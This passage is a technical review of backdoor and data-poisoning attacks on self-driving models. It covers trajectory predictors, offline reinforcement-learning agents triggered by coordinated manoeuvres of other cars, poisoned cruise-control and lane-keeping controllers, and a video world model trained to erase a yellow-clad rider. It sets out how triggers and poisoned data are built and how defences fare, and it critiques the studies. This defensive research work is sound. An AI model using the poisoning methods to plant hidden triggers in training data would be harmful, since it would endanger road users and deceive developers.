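Messaoud and colleagues tried several defences against the composite trigger, including a check for paths that leave the road. With the false curve, the share of off-road paths rose from 5% to 9% when 10% of the data was poisoned, and to about 17% when 30% was poisoned. With false braking, it stayed below 5% because the target slows down along its real route. An attacker can avoid this check by choosing a false path that stays on the road.

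Another defence, masking, hides part of the data during training so that the model can't rely on any one detail:

- Keeping only the last position of each road user raised the error against the false path by 2 metres at a poisoning rate of 10%, but by only 0.3 metres at 30%. The trigger car's place alone was enough for the model to learn from.
- Hiding half of each past path raised the error by 0.5 metres at 10% and by 0.1 metres at 30%.
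- Hiding each road user other than the target with a probability of 75% raised the error to 7.5 metres at 10%, about a metre short of the figure for an unpoisoned model. At 30%, the error was only 0.8 metres higher than without masking.

The paper concludes that masking does not remove the threat, which is fair for heavy poisoning. At the lower poisoning rate, however, hiding other road users nearly neutralised the backdoor, probably because the trigger was visible in only a quarter of the poisoned examples and the rest trained the model to forecast braking for no visible reason. On clean data, this masking raised an unpoisoned model's average error by only about 10 centimetres, but the average could hide larger errors in scenes where one vehicle's movement depends on another's.

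The team also clustered similar future paths so that a person could inspect a few from each group. They calculated that inspecting fewer than 200 of 9,041 examples would give a 99% chance of finding at least one false path, even with 5% of the data poisoned. Random sampling achieves the same result with 90 inspections and no clustering, because the chance that 90 random examples are all clean is 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%.

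Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2024) changed their verdict when they presented the work at a Swiss transport conference. They now reported in the abstract that off-road detection, masking and clustering were no better than inspecting random samples by hand, although they still recommended clustering in the conclusion. The revised verdict agrees with the calculation above. However, random inspection works only if the inspector can recognise a false path.

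### Poisoned scenes that look natural

*IMPOSITION* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) presents an attack designed to evade inspection. The attacker doesn't have the victim's model, so they use a substitute, called a surrogate. An automated search looks for movements by the attacking vehicles that make the surrogate forecast the wrong path for the target, such as a sudden lane change. These movements may look reckless, so a second search replaces them with smooth, safe driving that has a similar effect on training.

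To preserve that effect, the method compares gradients, adjusting the attacking vehicles until training on the natural-looking scene would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the attacker's forecast. This is clean-label poisoning because the target's recorded future stays correct.

The 2024 version of *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* disguises the attacking vehicle's movement by altering the road layout in the poisoned scene to fit it.

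Pourkeshavarz and colleagues count an attack as successful if it increases the forecast error by more than one metre. This standard is looser than requiring the forecast to be close to a chosen false path, because an error in any direction counts. The table shows how the success rate depends on whether the surrogate and the victim are the same type of model. The two have different weights even when they are the same type. In the 2023 tests, 5% of the data was poisoned.

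| Victim model | Version of the attack | Surrogate of a different type | Surrogate of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 2023 | 77.9% | 89.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 2023 | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| HiVT | 2024 | 91.1% | 96.2% |
| MMTransformer | 2024 | 78.6% | 85.9% |

Knowing the type of model usually helped the attacker, but the attack also worked well without that knowledge. Against Trajectron++, poison designed on AgentFormer was as effective as poison designed on Trajectron++ itself. Keeping a model secret therefore offers little protection against this attack. DERAIL's camera perturbations, by contrast, hardly transferred between different kinds of planner.

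Careful design of the scenes mattered more. In the 2023 tests, simpler hand-designed triggers, such as several cars copying the self-driving car's behaviour, succeeded only 64–67% of the time. They were also easier to notice. With these triggers, AgentFormer's forecasts stayed within half a metre of their usual accuracy in 77% of ordinary scenes, compared with 92% for the optimised triggers.

Standard defences had little effect on the 2023 attack. Searching the model's internal representations for a separate group of poisoned examples lowered the attack's success rate on AgentFormer from 89.5% to 87.4%. Limiting the gradients during training and adding noise to them lowered it to 85.2%, but also reduced accuracy in ordinary scenes.

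The 2024 version also tested smoothing, which removes odd jerks from the recorded movements before training. Smoothing lowered the attack's success rate from 91.1% to 88.4% with the road disguise, while the undisguised attack had a 64.1% success rate on smoothed data. This suggests that the disguise helps, but the published comparison doesn't include an undisguised attack on unsmoothed data, so it can't separate the effect of the disguise from that of the smoothing.

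Smoothing raised the poisoned model's average error in ordinary scenes from 0.75 to 2.18 metres, while an unpoisoned model trained on smoothed data had an error of only 0.78 metres. The backdoor still worked, but a developer who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would notice that something was wrong. The paper overlooks this when it concludes that smoothing is ineffective.

### Later work on predictors

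In 2025, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues published an extended journal version of their study, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models With Backdoors*. It adds a second predictor, Wayformer, and a second dataset, Argoverse 2, and again finds that poisoning 5% of the data is enough to implant a backdoor. The vulnerability is therefore not limited to Autobot or nuScenes.

The journal version also proposes a defence that works while the car is driving. Modern predictors calculate attention weights, which determine how strongly each surrounding vehicle influences the forecast for the target. The defence removes vehicles with abnormally high weights before the model makes its forecast. According to the abstract, this neutralises the triggers without reducing accuracy on clean data. However, the filter might also remove a vehicle that deserves a high weight, such as one braking hard directly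 in front of the target. This could cause a dangerous mistake in a situation too rare to affect the average accuracy.

Other researchers have continued to study attacks on unpoisoned predictors. *DTP-Attack* (2026), for example, describes a black-box attack on a trained predictor. Backdoor research has meanwhile moved on to models that control the car. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* describes an attack in which the manoeuvres of other vehicles directly trigger unsafe driving.

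## Manoeuvres of other vehicles as triggers

A false forecast is dangerous only if a planner acts on it. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead attacked agents that output steering and throttle. They poisoned the training data so that a coordinated movement by two nearby cars makes the agent swerve left or brake suddenly.

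The tests are closed-loop and use MetaDrive, a driving simulator with easy, medium and hard maps. The victim drives in the middle of three lanes, with the attacker's cars in the lanes on either side. There are three main triggers:

- Double pass: both cars pass the victim at the same time.
- Pass and overtake: one car passes while the other overtakes.
- Brake and overtake: one car brakes suddenly ahead on the left while the other overtakes.

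### Describing a manoeuvre with temporal logic

An attacker needs many slightly different examples of a trigger to teach it to an agent, and plotting the positions of two cars by hand would take a long time. Chen, Feng and colleagues instead give each attacking car simple driving rules, such as overtaking when there is room, then run the simulation and check whether the result fits a description of the manoeuvre.

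They write the description in temporal logic, a formal language for stating when something must happen. It has three basic statements about a car, a region of the road and a time window:

- Reach: the car is in the region at some moment during the window.
- Avoid: the car is outside the region throughout the window.
- Stay: the car is inside the region throughout the window.

Statements joined with "and" describe several cars at once. For the double pass, one car must reach a spot on the victim's left and the other a spot on its right, in matching time windows.

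A yes-or-no answer wouldn't show how close a failed attempt came, so each attempt gets a score. In the standard version of this method, d(t) is how far inside the region the car is at time t, with distances outside it counted as negative. Then

score of "reach" = the largest d(t) in the window,

score of "stay" = the smallest d(t) in the window,

score of "avoid" = the smallest −d(t) in the window.

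An attempt fits the description if its score is positive. Statements joined by "and" get the lowest of their separate scores. For example, if the left car gets 0.4 metres inside its region but the right car never comes closer than 6 metres to its own, the scores are 0.4 and −6, so the pair scores −6 and the attempt fails. After a failed attempt, the program randomly changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again.

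The experiments use only "reach", so the description specifies where each car must be at some moment in a time window, but not how it gets there.

### Training on near misses

For each successful attempt, the attacker records the victim's observations, replaces its actions with swerving or braking, and attaches a false reward. These altered recordings make up 10% of the training data.

Agents trained on this data alone often reacted to manoeuvres other than the trigger. For example, an agent that had learned the double pass also swerved when only one car passed. The two situations look similar to the agent, and nothing in the training data taught it to treat them differently.

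The attacker therefore adds near misses, which are attempts that scored −15 or lower, and leaves the victim's correct actions in place. To reduce its training error, the agent then has to distinguish the full trigger from a partial one. The attacker adds as many near misses as poisoned drives, so by the definition used here, the true poisoning rate is closer to 20%.

Harmless traffic resembling the trigger made agents trained without near misses fail in 78–100% of drives. Agents trained with near misses failed in at most 13% of drives in such traffic. On the medium and hard maps, poisoned agents failed more often than that even with no attacking cars present, so harmless traffic probably triggered few if any of the remaining failures.

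However, the test reused the starting positions and speeds that produced the training examples, so it shows that the agents learned those near misses, but not how they would respond to new ones. Neither the training nor the test included attempts that scored between −15 and 0. When the team moved the threshold to −10 to include closer near misses, the double pass caused failures in 91% of drives on the easy map instead of 100%. The attacker evidently has to give up some reliability to make the trigger more precise.

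A driver could also set off the backdoor by accident. To estimate how often this would happen, Chen, Feng and colleagues searched recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006 and found that about 0.13% of passes were double passes. They consider this rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden. But at this rate, a fleet of poisoned cars that was passed 100,000 times would have about 130 accidental triggers, probably enough for the developer to notice a pattern.

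### Who could alter the data

The assumed attacker is a malicious annotator whom the developer pays to label its recordings. The annotator can change recorded actions and rewards, but knows nothing about the learning algorithm and cannot control training. As evidence that such an attacker is realistic, the paper notes that the company Scale AI labelled the nuScenes and PandaSet datasets, and that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled BDD100K.

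These examples show that developers trust outsiders with driving data, but not that annotators could carry out this attack. Annotators mostly mark where other road users and lanes are. The attack has to change the steering and throttle values, which a car records automatically, and the rewards, which a developer would normally calculate with a formula. It also adds new drives with the attacker's cars in them, whereas annotators work on existing recordings.

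A company that supplies complete driving logs, or someone with access to the recording equipment, would fit the attack better. The attacker would also need to know the observation format and reward scale, although the paper assumes the attacker doesn't know how the developer set up the learning problem. The assumption about the algorithm is more convincing, because the same kind of poisoning affected agents trained with five different algorithms.

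### How often the agents failed

The main results are for CoptiDICE, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that had done well in earlier MetaDrive tests. The target behaviour is the sudden left turn. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 drives in which the car failed to reach its destination safely, so a car that brakes and never continues counts as a failure, as does one that crashes.

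| Agent and traffic | Easy maps | Medium maps | Hard maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean agent, no trigger | 0% | 23% | 18% |
| Poisoned agents, no trigger | 0% | 15–34% | 21–33% |
| Double pass | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass and overtake | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Brake and overtake | 90% | 73% | 56% |

The double pass always worked. On the easy map, it reduced the average reward from 368 to 8. The reward mostly measures distance travelled, so the car must have failed almost immediately. Brake and overtake, which requires the closest coordination, was the least reliable trigger. Another table in the paper swaps the medium and hard results for pass and overtake, so the difference between those maps isn't meaningful.

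The effect also depends on the algorithm used to train the agent. The next table shows failures on the hard maps for all five algorithms. BC is behaviour cloning, BC-safe is behaviour cloning trained only on drives with few safety violations, and CDT is a safety-focused algorithm based on a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

| Learning algorithm | Clean agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, trigger |
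|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| BC-safe | 27% | 36% | 71% |
| BCQ | 0% | 37% | 78% |
| CDT | 22% | 34% | 65% |
| CoptiDICE | 18% | 33% | 100% |

With behaviour cloning, the trigger caused failures in 90% of drives on the easy map and 71% on the medium one, but it did not raise the failure rate on the hard maps. The trigger still changed the agent's driving there, increasing its average distance from a clean agent's path almost twelvefold and reducing its average reward from 219 to 193. The effect may be weaker partly because behaviour cloning does not use rewards, so only the false actions can influence it. There must be other reasons, since BC-safe does not use rewards either and failed in 71% of hard drives. BC-safe's safety filter may even help the attacker. The poisoned drives pass the filter because they are short and contain few violations, and their share of the data grows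 as the filter removes unsafe clean drives.

CDT was more resistant than CoptiDICE on every map. Chen, Feng and colleagues suspect that the randomness in CDT's choice of actions sometimes leads it away from the target behaviour. *TrojanTO* (2026) offers another possible reason, having found that attacks based on false rewards are largely ineffective against models that, like CDT, treat decisions as a sequence to predict.

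The hard maps also show that the backdoor is not well hidden. Without any trigger, all five poisoned agents in the second table failed more often than their clean counterparts. BCQ's failure rate rose the most, from 0% to 37%, which a developer could hardly miss. But CoptiDICE's average reward on these maps barely changed, so a developer who checked only the reward would overlook its extra failures.

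### A movement or an arrangement of cars?

These agents probably didn't recognise a movement. At each step, the agent receives 259 numbers from the simulator. Of these, 240 are distances to surrounding vehicles, as a laser scanner would measure them, and the other 19 describe the car's own motion and its route. None gives another vehicle's speed, and the paper doesn't mention any memory of earlier steps for the main agents.

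With that input, two cars that have just passed look the same as two cars that have been driving ahead for a minute. The agent could still learn the arrangement of one car ahead on the left and another on the right, but the double pass would then be a static trigger, recognisable from a single moment.

One of the paper's observations supports this interpretation. The team tried to create a double pass that would trigger the backdoor only at 60 mph, but it worked at anything from 25 to 80 mph. Adding near misses at other speeds didn't help. The paper doesn't explain this, but one would expect it of an agent that responds to the cars' positions and can't observe their speeds. The weaker results for brake and overtake are also consistent with this interpretation, because braking is harder to detect from positions at one moment, though the paper's explanation, that complex triggers are harder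 to learn, would also account for them.

In *Don't Watch Me*, an earlier study, Yu and Liu (2022) tested manoeuvre triggers on agents with and without memory. The agents learned to choose between five actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, from the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles. In one of the triggers, a single car moves in front of the victim in its lane, holds its speed, then moves back and slows down. The attacker controls the training and, for a short time after the trigger, rewards the agent for crashing.

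An agent without memory crashed after 0–5% of triggers on a motorway and a two-way road. It crashed after 31% at a roundabout, but it crashed in 36% of drives there even without attackers. An agent with memory crashed after 33–79% of triggers. When Yu and Liu combined memory with attention weights for surrounding vehicles, the rate rose to 98.5–100%. The combined agent also drove best overall in normal traffic, so memory and attention improved its driving while making it easier to attack.

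Memory evidently mattered for learning a sequence of movements. Messaoud and colleagues found that even a predictor that receives past positions had difficulty learning a braking car at varying positions as a trigger. If agents without memory learn a two-car trigger almost perfectly, they have probably learned something simpler than a sequence.

The team could have settled the question by placing two cars ahead of a poisoned agent without having them pass it first. If the agent swerved, the count of double passes would underestimate accidental triggers, because it excludes cars that were already ahead. However, the poisoned CoptiDICE agents never failed on the easy map without the trigger, so ordinary traffic there either rarely produces this arrangement or doesn't match it closely enough to activate the backdoor.

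### The case against static triggers

Chen, Feng and colleagues do not test their claim that visual triggers are too sensitive to viewpoint, distance and lighting. The paper and its appendix report no experiments with a static visual trigger, and their agents receive no camera images in which one could appear. MetaDrive can provide camera images, so a comparison was possible.

Because the agents receive ready-made input, they also avoid the detection errors of a camera-based planner, which could spoil a coordinated trigger. The team's closest test of such errors was a fog simulation that set 5% of the distance readings to zero. CoptiDICE still failed after 89% of triggers on the medium map, compared with 100% in clear weather. This suggests that the attack tolerates some missing data, but real detection errors can affect an entire vehicle at once. The team did no physical tests and left planners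 such as UniAD to future work.

A single car overtaking the victim was enough to make CoptiDICE fail in every drive on all three maps. The paper reports the same for a single car that passes, but on the medium and hard maps those results match the double-pass results to the last decimal, even though the target behaviour was different. This looks like a copying error, so only the overtaking result counts as evidence. Chen, Feng and colleagues prefer two cars because a backdoor that responds to every overtaking car would soon be discovered.

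### Two defences during training

The team tested two defences against the double pass, smoothing and DP-SGD. Similar defences had done little to protect trajectory predictors. Smoothing averages each recorded action with its neighbours before training, and DP-SGD clips the gradients and adds noise to them.

| Target behaviour | No defence | Smoothing | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | 100% | 21–31% | 100% |
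| Sudden left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Smoothing was fairly effective against sudden braking. The paper suggests that it fails against the left turn because turning requires more complex coordination of steering and speed. A simpler explanation is that weaker braking may only slow the car, while a gentler left turn still takes it out of its lane.

The paper doesn't report how well the agents drove without a trigger after either defence was applied. This is a serious omission for smoothing, which also weakens genuine emergency braking in the training data. DP-SGD works best when poisoned examples produce unusually large updates, but Chen, Feng and colleagues think theirs do not.

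### What poisoning adds to dangerous driving

An attacker with a car can already endanger a vehicle with an unpoisoned planner by cutting in, as the tests with adversarial traffic showed. Poisoning takes much more preparation, so an attacker would need a further advantage to justify it. Poisoning could let the attacker choose what the victim's vehicle does, use an innocent-looking manoeuvre as the trigger, and stay out of the crash. One poisoned dataset could also affect every vehicle whose planner is trained on it.

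Performing the manoeuvre near a clean agent would be an easy way to test whether it is harmless without the backdoor. Chen, Feng and colleagues did not do this, so they can't rule out that the attacking cars caused some of the failures themselves. The near-miss tests suggest that the cars caused few, since similar traffic did little harm to agents trained to ignore it. But the brake and overtake manoeuvre includes sudden braking close to the victim, which is conspicuous.

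Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *BADControl*, made the missing comparison for a different target, the car's controller. In their main scenario, the victim uses adaptive cruise control to follow an innocent car, which is driving behind the attacker. The attacker slows down and speeds up in a steady rhythm. The innocent car also uses cruise control, so it copies these changes, and the victim eventually runs into it.

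| Victim's controller | Attacker's peak acceleration | Crashes, clean controller | Crashes, poisoned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 33% |
| PID | 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| LQR | 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 78% |
| LQR | 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

These results come from the CARLA simulator, at speeds between 72 and 104 km/h. The same manoeuvre never caused a crash with a clean controller, so the poisoning contributed to the crashes. The attacker's car was not involved in the collision. The most reliable version of the manoeuvre requires hard acceleration and braking, which other drivers would notice.

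The crash rates would probably be lower for production cars. The victim had no emergency braking or other means of evasion, and a human driver in the middle car might not pass on the rhythm as accurately.

### How a controller can hide a backdoor

A PID controller has only three adjustable numbers, called gains. LQR, the other type tested, calculates commands that balance staying on target against making large corrections. Neither has a large network that could store a rule such as "brake when two cars pass", so the backdoor in *BADControl* exploits how the whole car responds to repeated disturbances.

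Any car under automatic control reacts more strongly to some rhythms than to others, much as a swing responds to well-timed pushes. Let g(ω) be the factor by which the controlled car amplifies a regular disturbance of frequency ω. The attacker tries to maximise

‖G‖∞ = the largest g(ω) over all frequencies.

Engineers often tune controllers on recorded driving data. The attacker makes small changes to part of these recordings so that the tuning process produces a controller that strongly amplifies disturbances at one frequency. The controller must remain stable, meaning that disturbances die away once they stop, because an unstable controller would fail its first test. In ordinary traffic, few disturbances stay at that frequency for long, so the car drives normally. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker varies their own vehicle's speed at that frequency.

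In one example, the victim was still braking when the car ahead had begun to speed up, and still accelerating when that car slowed down again. The victim hit it about 12 seconds after the manoeuvre began, at a speed difference of 19 km/h. Moderate random errors in the attacker's acceleration did not change the number of crashes, while larger errors reduced it to about 60%.

This is a true manoeuvre trigger, because the rhythm can't be detected from any single moment. The error builds up physically from one cycle to the next, so the controller doesn't have to recognise a pattern.

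The attacker in Burbano and colleagues' study needs to know more than the one in Chen, Feng and colleagues' study, including the tuning method and how the car responds to commands, but has a more plausible way to reach the data. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the attacker could tamper with data loggers in test vehicles or corrupt an outside supplier's data. Either would give access to recorded measurements and commands.

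A second version of the attack targets lane keeping. Patches placed at regular intervals along the road make the car periodically misjudge its position as it drives over them. With a poisoned PID controller, 62% of the car's width crossed into the next lane, compared with 43% for a poisoned LQR controller. The team set the disturbance to the level at which a clean car just touches the lane marking, so the clean controllers' result was 0% by design, but the extra deviation is still due to the poisoning.

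The team also tested the cruise-control attack on small robots travelling at 1 metre per second. The poisoned controller caused a collision in half the trials with the gentlest manoeuvre and in all trials with stronger ones, while the clean controller caused none. The test used only two robots and the victim hit the attacker, so it doesn't show that the attacker can stay out of the crash.

### Finding and preventing the hidden peak

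Burbano and colleagues tested whether existing tools would reveal the backdoor by using Acero, a program that searches for manoeuvres that cause crashes. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash for the PID controller and none for the LQR controller. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find, because Acero always chooses the action that brings the cars closest to a collision at the next step, so it tends to miss a trigger that must first let the gap grow.

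An engineer could look for the peak without knowing the trigger, by calculating how the controlled car responds to each frequency. Control engineers already use this peak, ‖G‖∞, to design robust controllers. A high peak wouldn't prove that someone had tampered with the data, but it would be a reason to retune the controller.

Two defences operate during tuning. The first penalises large values. For PID, it penalises the gains directly, and it reduced the peak in both applications. For LQR, it penalises only intermediate values in the calculation, so the final controller can still have a high peak. It reduced the peak for lane keeping but had no effect for cruise control. Burbano and colleagues therefore developed a second defence for LQR, which guarantees a limit on the peak for every possible change to the data up to a chosen size. The guarantee fails if the attacker makes larger changes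 than the engineer allowed for.

A planner trained on clean data could still end up in a car with a backdoor if the separate controller that follows its waypoints is poisoned. Planners that output steering and throttle directly have no such controller to poison, but they also lack a small, separate component whose response to every frequency an engineer can easily calculate.

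## A backdoor that erases a rider from predicted video

*BADControl* puts its backdoor in the controller, which acts after the planner. In June 2026, Shuai, Xie and Zeng published *BadDreamer*, which attacks a model that runs before the planner and predicts what the car's camera will record next. They edited the model's training video so that it learned to predict an empty road when a delivery rider in yellow was approaching. A planner built on this model usually planned to drive on, even though the planner's own training data was unaltered.

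### Predicting video and planning from it

Driving world models learn to predict how a scene will unfold. *PlanWAM* (2026) divides them into those that generate future images or scene layouts and those that predict internal features to help with planning. Guan and colleagues point out that a model can generate realistic video without being a good planner.

The system under attack comes from Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025), in *VaViM and VaVAM*. Its first part, VaViM, predicts video. It turns each front-camera image into 576 tokens, chosen from a fixed vocabulary of 16,384, and treats a clip as one long sequence. Like a language model, it predicts each token q from the ones before it:

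P(q₁, …, qₙ) = P(q₁) · P(q₂ | q₁) · … · P(qₙ | q₁, …, qₙ₋₁).

This needs no human labels, so VaViM could train on more than 1,700 hours of driving videos from YouTube.

The second part is an action module trained by imitation. It combines VaViM's internal features with a command (left, right or straight) and produces six waypoints for the next three seconds. The two parts together are called VaVAM.

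### A rider who vanishes after four frames

Shuai and colleagues used eight-frame clips from nuScenes, with frames half a second apart. VaViM receives the first four frames and predicts the other four. The team inserted a rider with a yellow helmet and jacket into the first four frames. They adjusted the rider's size and position so that the rider appeared to approach, and matched the lighting to sun, rain or night. They left the last four frames unchanged, so the rider in a poisoned clip comes closer for four frames and is gone in the fifth.

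Training reduces the quantity

−Σ log P(qᵢ | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the future frames.

The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the data. Ordinary cyclists usually stay in view from one frame to the next, so the model keeps predicting them. The inserted riders always vanish, so the best prediction for them is an empty road. Each generated frame also becomes input for the next, so a rider missing from the first predicted frame is likely to stay missing.

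The training set had 28,130 clips, and the stated poisoning rates were 2.5% and 5%. At the higher rate, each pass through the data included 1,707 poisoned clips, which is 5% of the training and validation clips combined but 6% of the training clips alone. Either the true rate was slightly higher than stated, or validation clips were also used for training, which would make the results on clean data look too good.

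The team then froze each version of VaViM and trained an action module on it with unaltered recorded paths.

### Results with the rider in all four frames

The rider counts as erased if none of the four predicted frames shows them. This test is reasonable because few oncoming riders would have passed the car within half a second. A plan counts as unsafe if the car keeps going where it should slow down or stop. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first three.

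| Version of VaViM | Rider erased | Unsafe plan | Both | Unsafe plans when the rider was erased | Unsafe plans when the rider remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 67% | 6% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 81% | 100% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 93% | 55% |

The unpoisoned model also lost some riders, so the backdoor accounts for about 74 percentage points of the 86.2%.

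It's unclear how many clips the team tested. The appendix lists 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5% model, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%. Eight of the nine published percentages match whole numbers out of 80, so the test set probably had 80 clips. If the clips beyond those 28 came from the training data, the results would partly reflect memorisation. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, even with 80 clips.

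### Does the missing rider cause the unsafe plan?

Shuai and colleagues argue that the planner drives on because it inherits VaViM's error of treating the road as clear. If so, unsafe plans should be much more common when the rider is missing from the predicted video. That was true of the unpoisoned model. With 2.5% poisoning, however, the planner drove on in every clip where the rider remained in the video, but in only 81% of those where the rider vanished. The expected pattern returned at 5% poisoning, though the rider remained in only about six clips at that level.

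The poisoning affected the plans, but perhaps not through the predicted video. *BadDreamer* describes an action module that receives features of the predicted future. In Bartoccioni and colleagues' system, however, the module uses features that VaViM computes from frames it has already observed, and planning doesn't require generating video. They say the system's key limitation is that it does not yet use VaViM's predictions of the future for planning.

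The model therefore computes both the video and the plan from the same features. Poisoning may have weakened the representation of the rider in those features, which would affect both outputs without one causing the other. One way to check would be to train a small classifier to detect the rider from the features.

The argument would apply more directly to planners that predict the consequences of each candidate path and choose the best one, but Shuai and colleagues did not test such a planner. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, call it a "predictive safety illusion" when a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look safe.

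### What counts as an unsafe plan

The measure of unsafe planning is also problematic because the researchers had to decide what the car should have done. The human driver never encountered the inserted rider, so the recording doesn't show a correct response.

They then counted a plan as unsafe if it ended at least 1.0 ahead of the car, but gave no unit. If the unit is metres, the test is far too strict. A car braking firmly from 36 km/h, at 4 m/s², travels 12.5 metres before it stops, so even a successful stop would count as unsafe. The paper's own example of a good response, in which the car swerves left around the rider, would also count as unsafe.

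The figures for normal driving are also hard to interpret. The average distance between the recorded path and the closest of ten planned paths was 37.2 for the unpoisoned model and 33.8 for the 5% model, again without a unit. Bartoccioni and colleagues reported 1.0 to 1.1 metres for a model of the same size, using only five planned paths. An error of 37 metres would make the planner useless, since the fastest cars in nuScenes cover only about 40 metres in three seconds. Poisoning does not seem to have made normal driving worse, since the two figures are similar, but we can't tell from them whether it was good to begin with.

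All these tests are open-loop. *BadDreamer* did not measure collisions, though one figure caption describes one. NeuroNCAP, a simulator that inserts hazards into nuScenes scenes and renders new camera images as the car moves, already offered a suitable closed-loop test. When Bartoccioni and colleagues used it, a planner the same size as the one later attacked collided in 50% of head-on scenarios without any attack. They also noticed that their planners rarely braked hard or stopped completely, even for a bus standing in the road. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 82.5% of the unpoisoned model's plans counted as safe.

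In a closed loop, the car would plan again as the rider came closer and filled more of the image. That might make the rider harder to erase, but the trigger would also remain in view until impact. Only a closed-loop test could show which effect is stronger.

### A blue rider and a yellow bicycle

To find out what the 5% model had learned to recognise, the team tried two other objects.

| Object in the observed frames | Object erased | Unsafe plan | Both |
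|---|---|---|---|
| Rider in yellow | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

Neither the colour alone nor a rider alone reliably activates the backdoor. However, the failure rates for both controls are well above the unpoisoned model's 12.5% for the yellow rider. The paper gives no unpoisoned rates for the controls, so we don't know how many of these failures the backdoor caused. If the unpoisoned model also fails 12.5% of the time with a blue rider, the poisoning about doubled that rate, and a developer who tested the system on ordinary cyclists might notice.

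All the riders were composited into the images, partly by hand and partly with an image editor that follows text prompts, so the model might have learned to recognise traces of the editing. The blue riders were made the same way but were much less effective, so editing traces can't explain most of the result, though they may contribute to it. The team did not test a real rider in yellow.

### A trigger that works better when it lasts

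The yellow rider is a static trigger, but its effect depended on how long the rider was in view. A second test also included clips in which the rider appeared in only some of the four observed frames.

| Version of VaViM | Rider erased | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 77.6% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| 5% poisoned | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |

The results support the claim that a recognisable object triggers the backdoor more reliably when it persists across frames. This is weaker than the conclusion Shuai and colleagues draw, that the backdoor responds to a pattern in space and time. They did not test a stationary rider or one riding away, so the approach may be irrelevant. The effect of the number of frames is also hard to separate from that of the rider's apparent size, which grows from frame to frame. An appendix describes a cleaner comparison,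 with the rider in only the last two observed frames, but gives only example images, without success rates.

The model may also have trained on partial triggers. The team edited 1,500 frames for the 5% model, enough for 375 runs of four, but counted 2,613 poisoned training clips, or about seven per run. A four-frame window sliding along a recording overlaps a run of four edited frames in seven positions, only one of which contains all four. Most of the poisoned clips therefore probably showed the rider in only one to three observed frames, which would help explain why partial triggers worked so often.

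Attacks on world models for simulated robots suggest that the attacker can choose whether a trigger must persist over several frames to work. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) trained some of their poisoned models on clean frames followed by a single frame with the trigger, so that the backdoor would act at once. On a robot arm, the similarity between the chosen action and the attacker's target (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.02 before a red patch appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards.

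By contrast, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, placed a magenta sphere in view for about 16% of a task and also trained the model to keep favouring the attacker's action after the sphere had gone. In one task, this extra training reduced the error relative to that action from 0.80 to 0.008 after the sphere disappeared. While the sphere was visible, the error was about 0.02 with or without the extra training. Both of these attackers control the training process, whereas the attacker in *BadDreamer* only supplies data.

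### Why ordinary checks miss the fault

Developers often judge generated video by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better video. The unpoisoned VaViM scored 29.5, the 2.5% version 23.1 and the 5% version 22.8, so a developer choosing by FID would have picked a poisoned model. There is no obvious reason for poisoning to improve the video, so the difference probably comes from chance or from how the models were trained.

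An FID check would miss the backdoor even if the test clips contained yellow riders. The poisoned model predicts a realistic empty road, much like the real footage it trained on, and FID doesn't measure whether a particular rider is still in the video. Tests of normal driving miss this backdoor, as they miss others, because the trigger rarely appears.

Video quality was also a poor guide to safety in other attacks. In *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026), Guo, Liang and colleagues attacked trained driving video generators by altering the maps and object positions that guide them. FID rose by only about 9% on average, but planners trained on the altered videos did about 20% worse in open-loop tests. Riaño and colleagues found that their poisoned models were close to clean ones in image reconstruction and short-term prediction. Their backdoors were not always hidden, though, since a four-legged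 robot lost about a quarter of its normal performance.

A developer could look for the backdoor in VaViM by checking whether each road user in the observed frames is still present in the predicted ones. The developer wouldn't need to know the trigger, but the test clips would have to include something similar enough to activate the backdoor.

### Poisoning without false actions

The attackers who used passing cars as a trigger had to falsify the victim's recorded steering, throttle and rewards. In *BadDreamer*, the attacker changes only the video and leaves the recorded paths correct, which an outside supplier of driving footage could plausibly do. The attacker has less control, however, because the backdoor can make a car ignore a rider but can't make it swerve or brake on command.

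The method resembles clean-label poisoning because it leaves the future frames, which serve as the correct answers, unaltered. However, adding a rider to a street makes those frames wrong, whereas accelerating was still the right action after Kalra and colleagues added a red square to a racing game. Anyone who watched a poisoned clip to the end would see the rider vanish, and software that tracks objects between frames might also detect this, but checking only the recorded paths would not reveal the poisoning.

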